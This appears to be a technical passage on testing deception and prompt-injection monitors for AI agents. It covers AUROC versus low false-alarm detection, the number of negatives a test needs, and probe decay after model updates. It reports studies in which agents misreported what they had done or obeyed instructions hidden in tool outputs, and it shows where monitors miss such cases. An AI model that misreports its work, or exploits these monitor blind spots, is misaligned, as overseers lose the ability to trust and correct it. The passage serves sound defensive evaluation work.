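AUROC averages over all negatives, but the performance of a filter that allows few false alarms depends on the negatives that score highest. Suppose every deceptive conversation scores above 94% of the honest ones and below the other 6%. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that allows 5% false alarms is higher than every deceptive conversation's score, so the filter catches none of them.

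A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents that carried out everyday tasks and sometimes misreported what they had done. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught all 37 deceptive runs at a 5% false-alarm rate, but 57% of them at 2% and only 19% at 1%. If both classes had normally distributed scores with equal spread, a probe with that AUROC would have caught about 71% at 1%, so a few honest turns must have scored unusually high. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on unfamiliar data and caught 2% to 8% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

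Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92 over single runs, but with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. This is partly because each case combined up to ten runs, which gave harmless behaviour more chances to set off an alarm. Thresholds also transferred poorly to the test cases, where two other monitors set for at most 10% false alarms produced 19% and 20%.

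A small difference in AUROC can accompany a large difference in detection rate. On high-stakes requests, a classifier that used only the words had an AUROC of 0.940, and adding activations raised it to 0.957. With thresholds set for at most 5% false alarms, the detection rate rose from 38% to 64%. An acceptance test should therefore report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate that reviewers can handle.

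### How many negatives a low rate requires

If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 negatives, p is 0.99%, so a test with no false alarms supports a false-alarm rate below about 1%. One false alarm in 300 raises this upper limit to about 1.6%. Three false alarms, an observed rate of 1%, raise it to about 2.6%. With 100 negatives and no false alarms, the upper limit is 3%.

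The negatives must be independent and must match the unit that triggers an alarm, such as a single turn or a whole conversation. Three hundred paraphrases of 30 prompts give much less evidence than 300 separate prompts. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the length of a conversation. At a false alarm rate of 1% per turn, it reaches 15% over 16 turns if the turns are independent. The *AgentDecept* study measured rates per turn, and its agents averaged 16 turns, so the false alarm rate per run could be far higher.

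Gao's procedure sets the threshold at one of the highest-scoring negatives, and sets none when there are too few negatives. A 5% limit on the false-positive rate needs at least 59. One of the four tasks had only 23, so no threshold could qualify, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

Positives need a similar check, though a rougher estimate may be enough. If a probe catches 27 of 30 known cases, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 73% to 98%.

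Now suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, 10 of which are truly deceptive, and the probe catches all 10.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Negatives needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% | 29,956 |

At 1%, reviewers would read about 1,010 conversations to find 10. A second model could read the flagged conversations first, much as in the Gemini study. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms, about 50 would remain, but reviewers would never see any true cases it dismissed.

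### After deployment

The easiest check is to track the share of texts flagged, separately for each language, domain, prompt length and number of turns. This share can change because of an offset or because positives have really become more or less common, so reviewers should also label a random sample of flagged texts. Random samples of unflagged texts are little help in detecting missed cases when only 1 conversation in 10,000 is positive. Running a fixed set of known positives and hard negatives through the system at regular intervals gives a better warning.

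A probe needs a new test after the model itself changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze safety probes on two models, then updated the models in twelve ways. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by more than 0.05 in at most 3% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases. Privacy probes were the most fragile and refusal probes the least. For harmfulness probes, the median loss was only 0.024 AUROC, but detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points, so checking AUROC alone could miss the damage.

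Retraining on the updated model's activations recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the signal had moved rather than disappeared. Duan also realigned the activations without labels, which in a targeted test repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it. Model updates are well suited to alignment because running the same texts through the old and new models gives exact pairs of activations.

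If the probe still ranks the fixed set as well as before and only the flag rate or calibration has drifted, a new threshold or intercept is enough. If detection at the chosen false-alarm rate is still too low after that, the next step is to realign the activations or retrain on recent target text. Retraining makes sense when a target-trained probe does clearly better, or when reviewers find a new kind of deception or attack that the training data lacks. The replacement has to go through the whole acceptance procedure again, on test examples that nobody used to build or choose it.
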